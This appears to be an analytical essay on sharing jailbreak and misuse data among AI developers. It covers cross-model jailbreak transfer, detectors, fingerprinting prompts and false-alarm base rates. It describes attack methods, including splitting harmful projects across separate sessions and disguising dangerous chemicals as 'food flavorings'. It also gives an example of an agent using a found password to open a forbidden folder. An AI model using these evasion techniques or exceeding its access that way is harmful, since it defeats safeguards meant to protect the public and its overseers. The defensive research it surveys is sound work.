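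Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find jailbreaks professionally, and would benefit if developers treated people who do this better. But anyone can check their complaints about the non-disclosure agreements against the programmes' published terms. The claim that developers play down the severity of reports is harder to test, because developers grade reports in private by rules that outsiders mostly can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish those rules and, eventually, to let the clearinghouse they propose do the grading.

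### FLARE-AI and the proposed findings exchange

Academics have built part of the reporting system that developers lack. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Princeton, released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The centre has handled reports of ordinary software flaws since 1988. It notifies every affected company, keeps the flaw secret for an agreed period while they fix it, and then publishes an advisory.

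That procedure would solve the biologist's problem, because she could submit her jailbreak once and the centre would contact all four developers. But FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that it depends on developers being willing to engage. A company that ignores researchers' emails can also ignore forwarded reports. The usual timetable for publishing software flaws may also suit jailbreaks poorly. The details of a software flaw are fairly safe to publish once most users have installed the fix, but a published jailbreak might help someone find a variant that still works.

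On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for sharing what companies learn when their own AI systems go wrong. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that, under the draft principles, companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, the exchange would promptly notify any organisation affected, and members would study the causes together without assigning blame. At that point SAFE was a draft with an open call for others to help write the rules, and it had not yet collected any findings.

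SAFE would overlap with a misuse repository but not replace it. NVIDIA presents it as a response to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. An agent told to tidy a company's files might find an employee's password and use it to open a folder it was supposed to leave alone. In this case nobody attempted misuse, so there is no malicious prompt to store. A useful record would describe what the agent was trying to do, which barrier failed and what the operators noticed.

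Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, expects the most valuable reports to be of near misses, in which an agent tests a barrier and fails to get past it, because these never make the news. Companies have even less reason to volunteer near misses than actual breaches, which someone else may discover anyway. Members would be more willing to report them if they trusted that the reports would stay confidential.

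SAFE would also differ from the Frontier Model Forum in its scope and governance. It would treat open and proprietary systems alike, so it could reach companies that run freely downloadable models and have no place in the Forum. Its governing body would represent people from across the AI industry, not only the largest developers, and no single vendor could control the findings. The draft also proposes publishing some results, such as reusable tests and rules for detecting an attack, whereas the Forum keeps what its members exchange among themselves.

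## Whether one developer's misuse data protects another

Suppose developer A records a jailbreak on its own model and sends it to a competitor, developer B. This prevents harm only if all of the following are true:

1. B has not already seen the jailbreak.
2. The jailbreak transfers to B's model.
3. B can learn from it to block variants as well as the exact text.
4. B's fix arrives while people are still using the jailbreak.
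5. The people B blocks can't get the same help from a less protected model.

Researchers have tested some of these conditions separately, but none of their studies measured what changed when one developer received another's records. The Frontier Model Forum has published no results from its members' exchanges. Any estimate of what pooling is worth therefore has to rely on the tests of separate conditions.

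### The overlap calculation

Suppose A knows 600 jailbreak techniques, B knows 400, and 100 are common to both. A can tell B about 500 techniques that B doesn't know. If 40% of them work on B's model, 200 are useful:

(600 − 100) × 0.40 = 200

A gains less from the exchange. B can offer it 300 new techniques, and 120 of those would be useful if they transferred at the same rate.

The table shows how B's gain changes with the number of shared techniques and the rate of transfer.

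| Techniques in common | 10% transfer | 40% transfer | 60% transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 200 | 300 |
| 250 | 35 | 140 | 210 |
| 400 | 20 | 80 | 120 |

Even if developer A already knows every technique that developer B knows, B gains 80 techniques from A if the transfer rate is 40%. If no techniques transfer, B gains nothing, however different the two lists are.

The formula probably overstates B's gain, because techniques that work on many models tend to spread, so both developers are likely to have seen them. Suppose 240 of A's 600 techniques (still 40%) work on B's model, including all 100 that B already knows. Then only 140 of the 500 new techniques, or 28%, are useful to B.

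If B blocks 90% of those 140 techniques, and attackers have abandoned a third of them before the fix arrives, the exchange has stopped 84 techniques that were still in use. The count also treats every technique as equally severe.

### Whether developers see different attacks

AI developers don't publish their records of attacks, so outsiders can't measure how much the records overlap. Commercial lists of suspicious internet addresses barely overlap, but jailbreak records probably overlap more, because people trade jailbreaks for many models on the same forums.

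Developers can already learn many attack techniques from published research without joining a pool. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that publishes standard tests for AI systems, sorts attacks from this research into eight categories and implements examples from each.

A pool would add more if it held unpublished jailbreaks. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Gleave said that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and that such jailbreaks are becoming valuable secrets, like software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. Someone who has spent weeks on a jailbreak has good reason not to post it on a forum. One developer might catch that person using it while another has never seen it.

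Two developers could easily misjudge how much their lists overlap, because the same attack can go by different names. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues collected 6,366 mentions of attacks from papers on language model security. Merging duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks, one of which had appeared under 29 names. If B has already recorded 100 of A's 500 techniques under other names, B's gain at 40% transfer falls from 200 techniques to 160.

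Even if the same people attack two developers' models, the developers will record different successful attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from contests in which members of the public try to break AI models. In November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At those rates, 100,000 attempts on each would give OpenAI 300 successful jailbreaks to study and NVIDIA 11,400. Some attempts that failed on OpenAI's model might well work on NVIDIA's, so a developer with weak safeguards could also learn from attempts a competitor blocked.

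### How often jailbreaks transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, the largest controlled study of transfer, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, then compared the models in 380 pairs.

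To measure how alike two models were, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose internal representations were most similar in each model, then checked how closely the two lists matched. For example, both models might place a question about sourdough near other baking questions, or one might place it near chemistry questions instead.

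When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of whether it would work on the other. Among less similar models, the results varied widely. The researchers also trained some models on other models' answers to harmless prompts, which made each pair more alike and increased transfer. The version published in 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, argues that jailbreaks transfer because models represent language in similar ways, not because of incidental flaws. If so, a company that copies a competitor's model by distillation may also copy some of its weaknesses.

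*JailBound* (2026) built attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized open model from Alibaba, and ran them unchanged on eight other models. Commercial models seem harder to attack this way.

| Target | Developer | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | 41.9% |
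| Gemma 9B | Google | 43.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 44.4% |
| Yi 6B | 01.AI | 56.3% |

The smaller Qwen model is closely related to the one used to build the attacks, but it was no easier to break than most of the unrelated open models. The three commercial models are more than a year old, and their successors may resist these attacks better. Gleave thinks attacks built on open models transfer less well than they used to, as companies' training methods have diverged.

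An attack can seem to transfer when the model would have given harmful answers without it. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested attacks that use images. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26% of the requests under the study's new attack and 24% with no attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% with no attack to 20% under the new one. The researchers built the attack on a far smaller model and suspect that the difference in size prevented transfer. Companies in a pool would exchange jailbreaks found on large commercial models, which may transfer better.

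Other estimates are higher. The attack that transferred best in *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, worked on other models about 43% of the time on average. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, an automated attacker succeeded 73% of the time on one specially defended model and 57% on another.

These percentages aren't comparable, because each study uses its own definition of success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) judged the same kind of attack in two ways. Its success rate was 96.0% when the test only searched the answers for certain keywords, and 2.7% when an AI judge assessed them under stricter instructions. A keyword search can count an answer as a success because it contains no stock refusal phrases, even if the answer is useless to an attacker.

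### Transfer between leading commercial models

FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 are closer to the evidence a pool would need, because they used the same attacks on four leading commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

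The team used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, it first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it worked on fewer than half. It tested the remaining attacks on 24 more requests in each area, and then on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

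| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These results also give a minimum rate of transfer. The expert chose only 500 attacks, but the successes on Grok and Gemini add up to 616, so at least 116 attacks worked on both. That is at least half of the attacks that broke Gemini and at least 30% of those that broke Grok. None of them was a universal jailbreak on Claude or GPT.

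The minimum may be high for jailbreaks in general, because the tester chose techniques that tend to work on many models. An attack might also have worked on chemical questions in one model and cyber questions in the other. Even so, the recipient's safeguards matter a lot. The jailbreaks that broke Grok would have been a useful warning to Google, but without changes they would not have revealed a universal jailbreak on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

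The automated judges missed about 24% of the successful attacks in a sample that people had checked, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini may be higher. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which take more resources but work better against strong safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI might still gain a lot by exchanging data on those attacks.

### Learning to block variants

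Exact copies of old jailbreaks are of little use to a developer. It needs to learn how an attack works, because the exact wording may never appear again. In *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of models' safety and security, Grok 4.1 scored 99% and 97% for resisting two sets of known attacks, but only 38% for resisting an attack that adapts to the model. Google's Gemini 3 scored about 95% and 96% on the known attacks and 20% on the adaptive one. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked widely shared prompts already, so they rebuilt the public techniques in new forms.

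One example of an attack may be enough to build a defence against similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six types of attack. An AI model wrote up to 1,000 similar prompts per type, and the researchers trained a safety classifier on these and harmless prompts.

On average across three models, the classifier cut the success rate of attack types it had seen by a factor of more than 240, and of variants it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Much of this reduction came from the generated prompts. Without them, the average success rate across both groups was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

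If this holds for current models, B would gain far more from one clear example of a new type of attack than from A's next thousand examples of an old one. But Peng and colleagues simulated a single developer learning from attacks on its own model. They also wrote the variants themselves, and a real attacker who knew about the new classifier might have found better ones. Anthropic's response to Amazon's report in June 2026 is more recent evidence that a developer can learn from another company's findings.

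Learning from examples works best if most new jailbreaks reuse old elements. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) found that most of the jailbreak conversations it analysed combined several techniques, and Gleave said almost none of FAR.AI's techniques worked alone. FAR.AI's 67 techniques could produce more than 100 million different attacks. No database could list them all, but a classifier might learn to recognise the techniques.

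Iyer and colleagues estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks add something new to their classification, down from 27% in late 2023. The true share could be higher because their software missed obscure attacks more often than well-known ones. Their rates for each category also count every mention of an attack, so novelty looks rarer when many papers repeat a famous one. Still, all 2,521 distinct attacks fit into 401 types, or about six per type.

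### What a developer can learn alone

A developer may be able to keep up with gradual changes in jailbreaks without anyone else's data. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023 by date. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

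The researchers then retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications of the new prompts as labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. Having people label every prompt did not improve the result.

Retraining failed on completely new kinds of attack. The researchers tried two types of automated attack that were absent from the data, and the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones. A pool could help here, because a detector that misses most examples of a new attack can't flag enough of them for its own retraining.

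Even then, B has an alternative to waiting for A's report. The researchers built a second system that took any prompt with a harmful answer, replaced the harmful request in it with others, and checked whether a model answered those too. It needed no earlier examples and caught 51% of the successful attacks of one new type and 79% of those of the other.

A new developer might benefit more from a pool than an established one. When the researchers started with only one week of human-labelled data, a detector retrained weekly on its own verdicts caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, while one retrained on human labels caught 99.8%. Both wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. A pool of carefully labelled examples could supply the labels a new developer lacks.

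These figures probably overstate how well the detector works. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were made by inserting different harmful requests into 76 texts from one public website. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to evade it.

### Whether the fix arrives in time

A warning from developer A helps developer B only for the time B would otherwise have remained exposed. Suppose a new jailbreak starts to spread on 1 March. A notices it on 5 March, B would have noticed it on 25 March, and B needs five days to update its classifier. If A warns B immediately, B is protected from 10 March instead of 30 March, a gain of 20 days. If A's lawyers take two weeks to approve the exchange, the gain falls to six days.

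There is little public evidence on how quickly developers fix jailbreaks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its models every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks. The paper allows the developer a month to bring a rising risk under control, but calls that figure arbitrary. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within three weeks of Amazon's warning, but the company was under unusual pressure during the Fable 5 shutdown.

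Peng and colleagues point out that fixing jailbreaks quickly works best when each failure does little damage. If a jailbreak helps someone write scam emails, blocking it after a week still prevents most of the scams. But if a single answer supplies the missing step for a biological weapon, a fix the next day may be too late for developer B. A's warning could still protect B if the attacker hadn't yet tried B's model.

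Improving safeguards as a whole takes much longer than blocking one jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies described models that at first took ten minutes to break and six months later took seven hours. The institute still broke every model it tested. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards in their tests to more than a year of work.

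### Do weaker developers lack data or defences?

FAR.AI's results suggest that Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, mainly lacked defences they could have copied. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already use publicly described defences against each one. These defences include separate classifiers for requests and answers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it replies.

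A shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap well. Most of the techniques were public, and finding a universal jailbreak on Grok with FAR.AI's software cost an average of $58. Either company could have built similar software and generated as many examples as it wanted. Google had also been part of the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement for over a year, and whatever it received had not been enough to protect Gemini.

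The biology results support the same conclusion. The attacks that experts chose included ten universal jailbreaks for biological questions on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one. SpaceXAI could evidently strengthen a safeguard when it worked on one. Gleave says developers started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it.

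He also says that developers have different priorities. When FAR.AI reports a serious universal jailbreak, one developer may treat it as an emergency while another replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap". Sending the second developer more jailbreaks would probably achieve little.

A developer may struggle to copy a competitor's classifier from a published description alone. Building one that blocks questions about nerve agents without blocking pesticide research takes good examples of both. Gleave suggests that developers could share the datasets they use to teach models to refuse, their recipes for generating such data, and a common scale of severity. He also thinks biology has a clearer boundary between safe and dangerous questions, partly because there is a public scale for grading them. If he's right, shared judgements about which questions to refuse could help weaker developers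 more than a larger collection of jailbreaks.

FAR.AI has an interest in the subject, since it wrote the standard that Google and SpaceXAI failed. Its comparison also dates from July. In Gray Swan's November tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%. Google trailed by much less than FAR.AI's cost estimates would suggest, although the two tests measure different things.

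Grok may have improved too. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, an undated ranking by a security company, puts a later version, Grok 4.7 High, third for security. FAR.AI had sent the companies its unredacted findings before publishing them. Any improvement since could have come from the examples in those findings, from better defences or from embarrassment at a low ranking.

### When attackers can use another model

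If developers A and B both block an attacker, the attacker can try a third developer. The cheapest model to jailbreak that is still capable enough for the attacker's task therefore limits what a pool can achieve. In July, someone who failed to break Claude Fable 5 could have switched to Grok 4.5 and expected to find a universal jailbreak using FAR.AI's software for less than the price of a restaurant meal for two.

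Open-weight models are a more lasting problem, because a developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that once someone shares a way past such a model's safeguards, others can use that method indefinitely. According to Davies's summary, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open model.

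Some open models do well in standard tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored higher overall than Claude 4.5 for resisting jailbreaks in *aiXamine*. But those tests only sent prompts to the model. Someone who has downloaded it can alter the model itself to remove its tendency to refuse, and nobody can cut off their access by closing an account.

Open models are also not far behind closed ones in ability. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap, security is not* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It adds that the Chinese model Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. In F5's comparison of 31 models, GLM-5.2, another open model, ranked fourth for capability but 24th for security.

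The value of pooling therefore depends on what the attacker wants. Any recent open model can write a convincing scam email, so blocking that request on every closed model would mostly inconvenience people who don't know about open models. But finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software may require one of the best closed models. Blocking a jailbreak for that task could delay an attacker by several months and might give the software's makers time to find and fix the flaw first.

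## Choosing what to store and what a match should trigger

Suppose a user gets developer A's model to build a fake bank login page by describing the job as a website migration. A could give developer B the user's exact words, a fingerprint of them, a description of the trick, a set of labelled examples, a trained classifier or the user's account details. Each would help B catch different misuse attempts and do different damage if it leaked.

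| What A shares | What B can catch | What B will miss | What it reveals about users | Value to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | Copies, and rewordings if B analyses the text | New techniques | Anything the user typed | High while the jailbreak works |
| Hash of the prompt | Copies, or near copies with some hashes | Paraphrases and translations | Little, though anyone can test a guess against it | Low |
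| Numerical representation of its meaning | Many paraphrases and translations | Varied attacks and new techniques | Often much of the text | Moderate, as a thief may recover the prompt |
| Description of the technique | New prompts that use the technique | Techniques nobody has described | Usually nothing | High, as it works as instructions |
| Labelled examples | Requests similar to the examples | Unfamiliar kinds of attack | Nothing if invented, a lot if real | High if they include working jailbreaks |
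| Trained classifier | Requests similar to its training data | Unfamiliar kinds of attack | Usually little | Moderate, as attackers can practise on it in private |
| Account identifiers | The same person on another service | Anyone who opens a fresh account | Who they are and what A suspects | High for blackmail, low for jailbreaking |

A description of the technique with some invented examples looks like the best choice for most entries. It covers rewordings and needn't contain anything a user typed. Its main drawback is that a stolen description could help someone write new jailbreaks long after developers had blocked the original.

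### Why hashes work for videos but not for prompts

Someone who reposts a propaganda video wants people to see that video, so they can't change it much, and its perceptual hash usually stays close to the original's. Someone who rewords a prompt only needs the model to understand it, so they can replace every important word. The publisher's chatbot that must not name the murderer might receive these two requests:

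- Write the answer sheet for a quiz on the new novel, including the murderer's name.
- My pupils have sat a test on this book. Who should they have put as the culprit?

Two requests can ask for the same thing but share only words like "a", "on" and "the". Conversely, "Write an email warning customers about a fake login page" and "Write an email sending customers to a fake login page" are nearly identical as text, but only the second asks for help with fraud.

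SimHash, the nearest equivalent of a perceptual hash for text, gives similar hashes to texts that share most of their words. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) compares it with a method based on meaning. The researchers work at Microsoft, where privacy rules stop separate AI services from sharing users' prompts, so these services face much the same problem as separate companies.

Both methods recognised nearly all the prompts in which the researchers had replaced up to ten words with synonyms. When a language model rewrote whole prompts, SimHash's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, fell to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for the method based on meaning.

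That method uses an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. BinaryShield turns a suspicious prompt into a fingerprint in four steps:

1. Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. An embedding model turns the remaining text into 768 numbers.
3. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each of the others becomes a 0.
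4. Software flips some of these bits at random, so that nobody can be sure of the originals.

Another service makes fingerprints of its own logs in the same way and counts the bits that differ, as PDQ does for pictures.

A privacy setting, α, controls the fourth step. Each bit keeps its value with probability e^α ÷ (e^α + 1). In the main tests α was 2, so about 92 of the 768 bits flipped. Lowering α to 0.25 gave more privacy but made matching less accurate. About 336 bits flipped, and the F1 score for rewritten prompts fell to 0.65.

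### What looser matching costs

Matching prompts by their embeddings works well on familiar attacks but poorly on varied ones. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) compared new prompts with 13,811 known English attacks, using a threshold set to flag no more than about 1% of harmless prompts. In a test set made up mostly of familiar templates, the matcher caught 92% of the English attacks and between 79% and 88% after translation into Russian, Chinese or Arabic. In the most varied test set, it caught 3% of the English attacks.

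Loosening the threshold catches more attacks, but it can also flag most harmless prompts. In another test, the matcher caught 98% of English attacks with the full list but wrongly flagged 80% of harmless prompts. With a quarter of the list, it caught 95% and wrongly flagged 63%.

Adding entries to a pool has much the same effect as loosening the match threshold, because each stored prompt matches everything close to it, including some harmless requests. If five developers combined their lists, they would probably need a stricter threshold than any of them used alone, and would miss some of the extra attacks they had hoped to catch.

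BinaryShield has a similar problem despite its impressive score. Half of its test pairs were attacks and half were unrelated harmless prompts. On that set, 92% precision and 95% recall mean that about one in twelve harmless pairs matched. A service with millions of ordinary conversations would need a far stricter threshold.

### What a stolen embedding gives away

Companies sometimes store embeddings instead of text to protect privacy. For example, *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes embeddings as an anonymised alternative to keeping users' raw prompts. However, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) shows that storing embeddings may not protect privacy.

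They trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess. The second model compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and revises the text, repeating this up to five times. With one of OpenAI's commercial embedding models, the attack exactly recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Training took about two and a half days on five graphics cards.

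The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, so a jailbreak several pages long may be harder to recover. The health questions may also have been easier to recover because many used stock phrases. But if the database held a short medical question that a classifier had flagged by mistake, a leak could hurt an innocent person.

Adding random noise to embeddings makes the attack harder. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) reports that conventional methods largely fail on noisy embeddings, and proposes one designed to handle the noise. Gill and colleagues did not test whether anyone could reconstruct prompts from BinaryShield's fingerprints. Until someone tests this, an operator should guard the fingerprints as carefully as the prompts.

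### Sharing techniques, examples and classifiers

A description of an attack technique can catch prompts that no longer resemble the original jailbreak. GuardrailAgent first compares a prompt with stored jailbreaks. If it finds no close match, it has a language model compare the prompt with summaries of attack methods taken from research papers. When Chang and colleagues reworded jailbreaks to evade the first check, more got past it, but the two checks together caught a larger share than they had before the rewording.

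The extra check is slow and expensive. A harmless prompt that goes through the whole system takes about ten seconds and costs about $0.009, so checking 100 million prompts would cost $900,000. The system also wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts in its test. A developer might sensibly reserve this sort of check for prompts that a cheaper one has already flagged.

Labelled examples needn't come from real users. Anthropic built a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a US government agency. The agency couldn't share classified information, and Anthropic needed to protect its users' conversations, so the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that wasn't too secret for Anthropic's staff to use. Anthropic invented hundreds of test prompts, and the agency checked that the classifier's verdicts matched the intended labels.

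The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, but on real traffic it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. This isn't surprising, since a few hundred clear-cut examples can't establish a very low error rate. Even if 300 of them had been harmless, flagging none would still have been consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 1%.

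Invented examples are more useful if they include harmless requests that look suspicious. For the bank login page, A might add a request from a bank's security team for a page to use in staff training. B could easily generate more requests for fake login pages itself, but it would find A's judgement about the borderline cases harder to reproduce.

A finished classifier would save B the most work, but it may not run on B's system. In the version of Anthropic's safeguards that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage reads the internal activity of the model it protects. B's model has different internals, so B would have to retrain that stage.

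Their work also suggests that an entry should include the model's reply. Some attackers had persuaded a model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. Others scattered a harmful question across a long piece of code, so the request looked harmless until the model reassembled it. A repository that stored only the request or only the reply could lose the evidence of misuse. The developer could replace the dangerous part of the reply with a summary.

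### Misuse spread over many sessions

An entry for a single prompt will miss a project that the user has split into harmless-looking pieces. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) divided two projects, a phishing kit and a petrol bomb, into steps and gave each step to a fresh AI agent with an innocent explanation. For example, one agent copied a login page for a supposed site migration, and another drafted an email about resetting a password.

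The researchers counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the parts on their checklist. Across nine models, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when the steps were requested all at once, 26% when they were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when they were split across separate sessions. The increase did not appear in every model.

A detector that judged each session separately caught only 44.6% of the attacks, though 96.2% of its alarms were correct. Magnet, the researchers' alternative, keeps a checklist of attack parts for each user. It ticks off each part a model supplies, such as a working login form, and flags the user once enough of the list is complete. Magnet caught 75% of the attacks, and about 95% of its alarms were correct.

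Developers could share these checklists without sharing any user data, although experts would have to write one for each kind of attack in advance. But a checklist wouldn't help if the user asked developer A's model for the login page, developer B's for the email and developer C's for the finishing touches, because each developer would tick only one or two items. Isak and Dressman did not test this, but they expect that sending each step to the model least likely to object would work even better.

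To catch such a user, developers would have to link accounts through payment cards, devices or similar clues. That would mean exchanging details about people whose individual conversations look harmless, which is much more intrusive than exchanging jailbreaks. Lantern's members share account details to fight child sexual exploitation, but that is a narrow subject, and the law is clear about its core cases. An AI repository should include account identifiers only when one developer already has strong evidence of a serious plot.

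### Why most matches would be false

Real misuse is rare, so even an accurate matcher can produce mostly false alarms, as Amazon's image scanner did. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are real misuse. Its matcher catches 800 of these and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest, or about 10,000 conversations. The share of flags that are right is:

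800 ÷ (800 + 10,000) = 7.4%

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Assumption | Correct flags | False flags | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 800 | 10,000 | 7.4% |
| The matcher catches all the misuse | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.1% |
| It wrongly flags 0.001% of harmless conversations | 800 | 1,000 | 44% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations | 800 | 1,000,000 | 0.08% |
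| There are 10,000 cases of misuse, and it catches 80% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 44% |

Reducing false positives improves the result a great deal, while catching every case hardly improves it. The 1% false-positive rate that Alanova and colleagues treated as strict would give the developer's staff a million false alarms to review. Even in the original example, reviewing 10,800 flags at five minutes each would take 900 hours.

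*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in tests of real detectors, which look for AI agents under an attacker's control. When 2% of cases were attacks, one detector produced 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. When 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms were correct. Misuse in the illustrative example is a hundred times rarer than that 0.1% attack rate.

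Most published scores come from tests in which attacks are common. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that an F1 score from such a test is a poor predictor of how a monitor will perform in use. It recommends basing the threshold on the number of flags staff can review. If they can read only 2,000 conversations, the developer needs a threshold that produces about 2,000 flags, even if that means catching fewer attacks.

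A developer can raise the share of flags that are correct by checking only the riskiest requests, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests for detecting fraud. Suppose one million of the 100 million conversations concern hacking or dangerous chemicals, including 900 of the 1,000 cases of misuse. If the matcher still catches 80% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.01% of other conversations, it produces 720 correct flags and 100 false ones.

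That is probably too optimistic, because harmless conversations about hacking resemble attacks more than conversations about recipes do. If the false-positive rate in this group were ten times higher, there would be about 1,000 false flags, and 42% of all flags would be correct. In the study of hijacked agents, at a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of the detector's flags were correct when the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when they were difficult.

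### What should qualify as an entry

Using a jailbreak is weak evidence that someone wants to cause harm. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least weekly. Over a quarter had tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused to give. Of these, 129 wanted to test the chatbot's limits, 121 did it for entertainment and 120 wanted particular information; some gave more than one reason. One person was writing a book with a gory scene.

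Few people would admit in a survey that they wanted to hurt someone, and "particular information" could cover almost anything. The survey also dates from the summer of 2024, when people were using older models. But if even a tenth of a chatbot's 10 million regular users behaved this way, listing every jailbreaker would put a million people on the list, most of them probably harmless.

The subject of a request is not much better as evidence. A question about how a virus enters human cells could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups for Fable 5's classifiers:

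| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its defences | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Analysing how a piece of malware works | Allow |

Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk group differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. It blocks both until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. If it added the blocked requests to a shared database as "misuse", a developer that had already verified its customers would receive entries that match those customers' ordinary work.

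An inclusion rule therefore needs separate tests for severity and for evidence of intent. The severity scales that Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have proposed rate what a jailbreak can do, even if a paid tester found it. A man who asks how to poison his neighbour and is refused has shown alarming intent without finding a flaw in the model.

| | Weak evidence of harmful intent | Strong evidence of harmful intent |
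|---|---|---|
| Minor jailbreak, or none | Keep it out | The developer deals with the user itself |
| Severe jailbreak | Share the technique but nothing about the user | Share the technique, and consider sharing account details |

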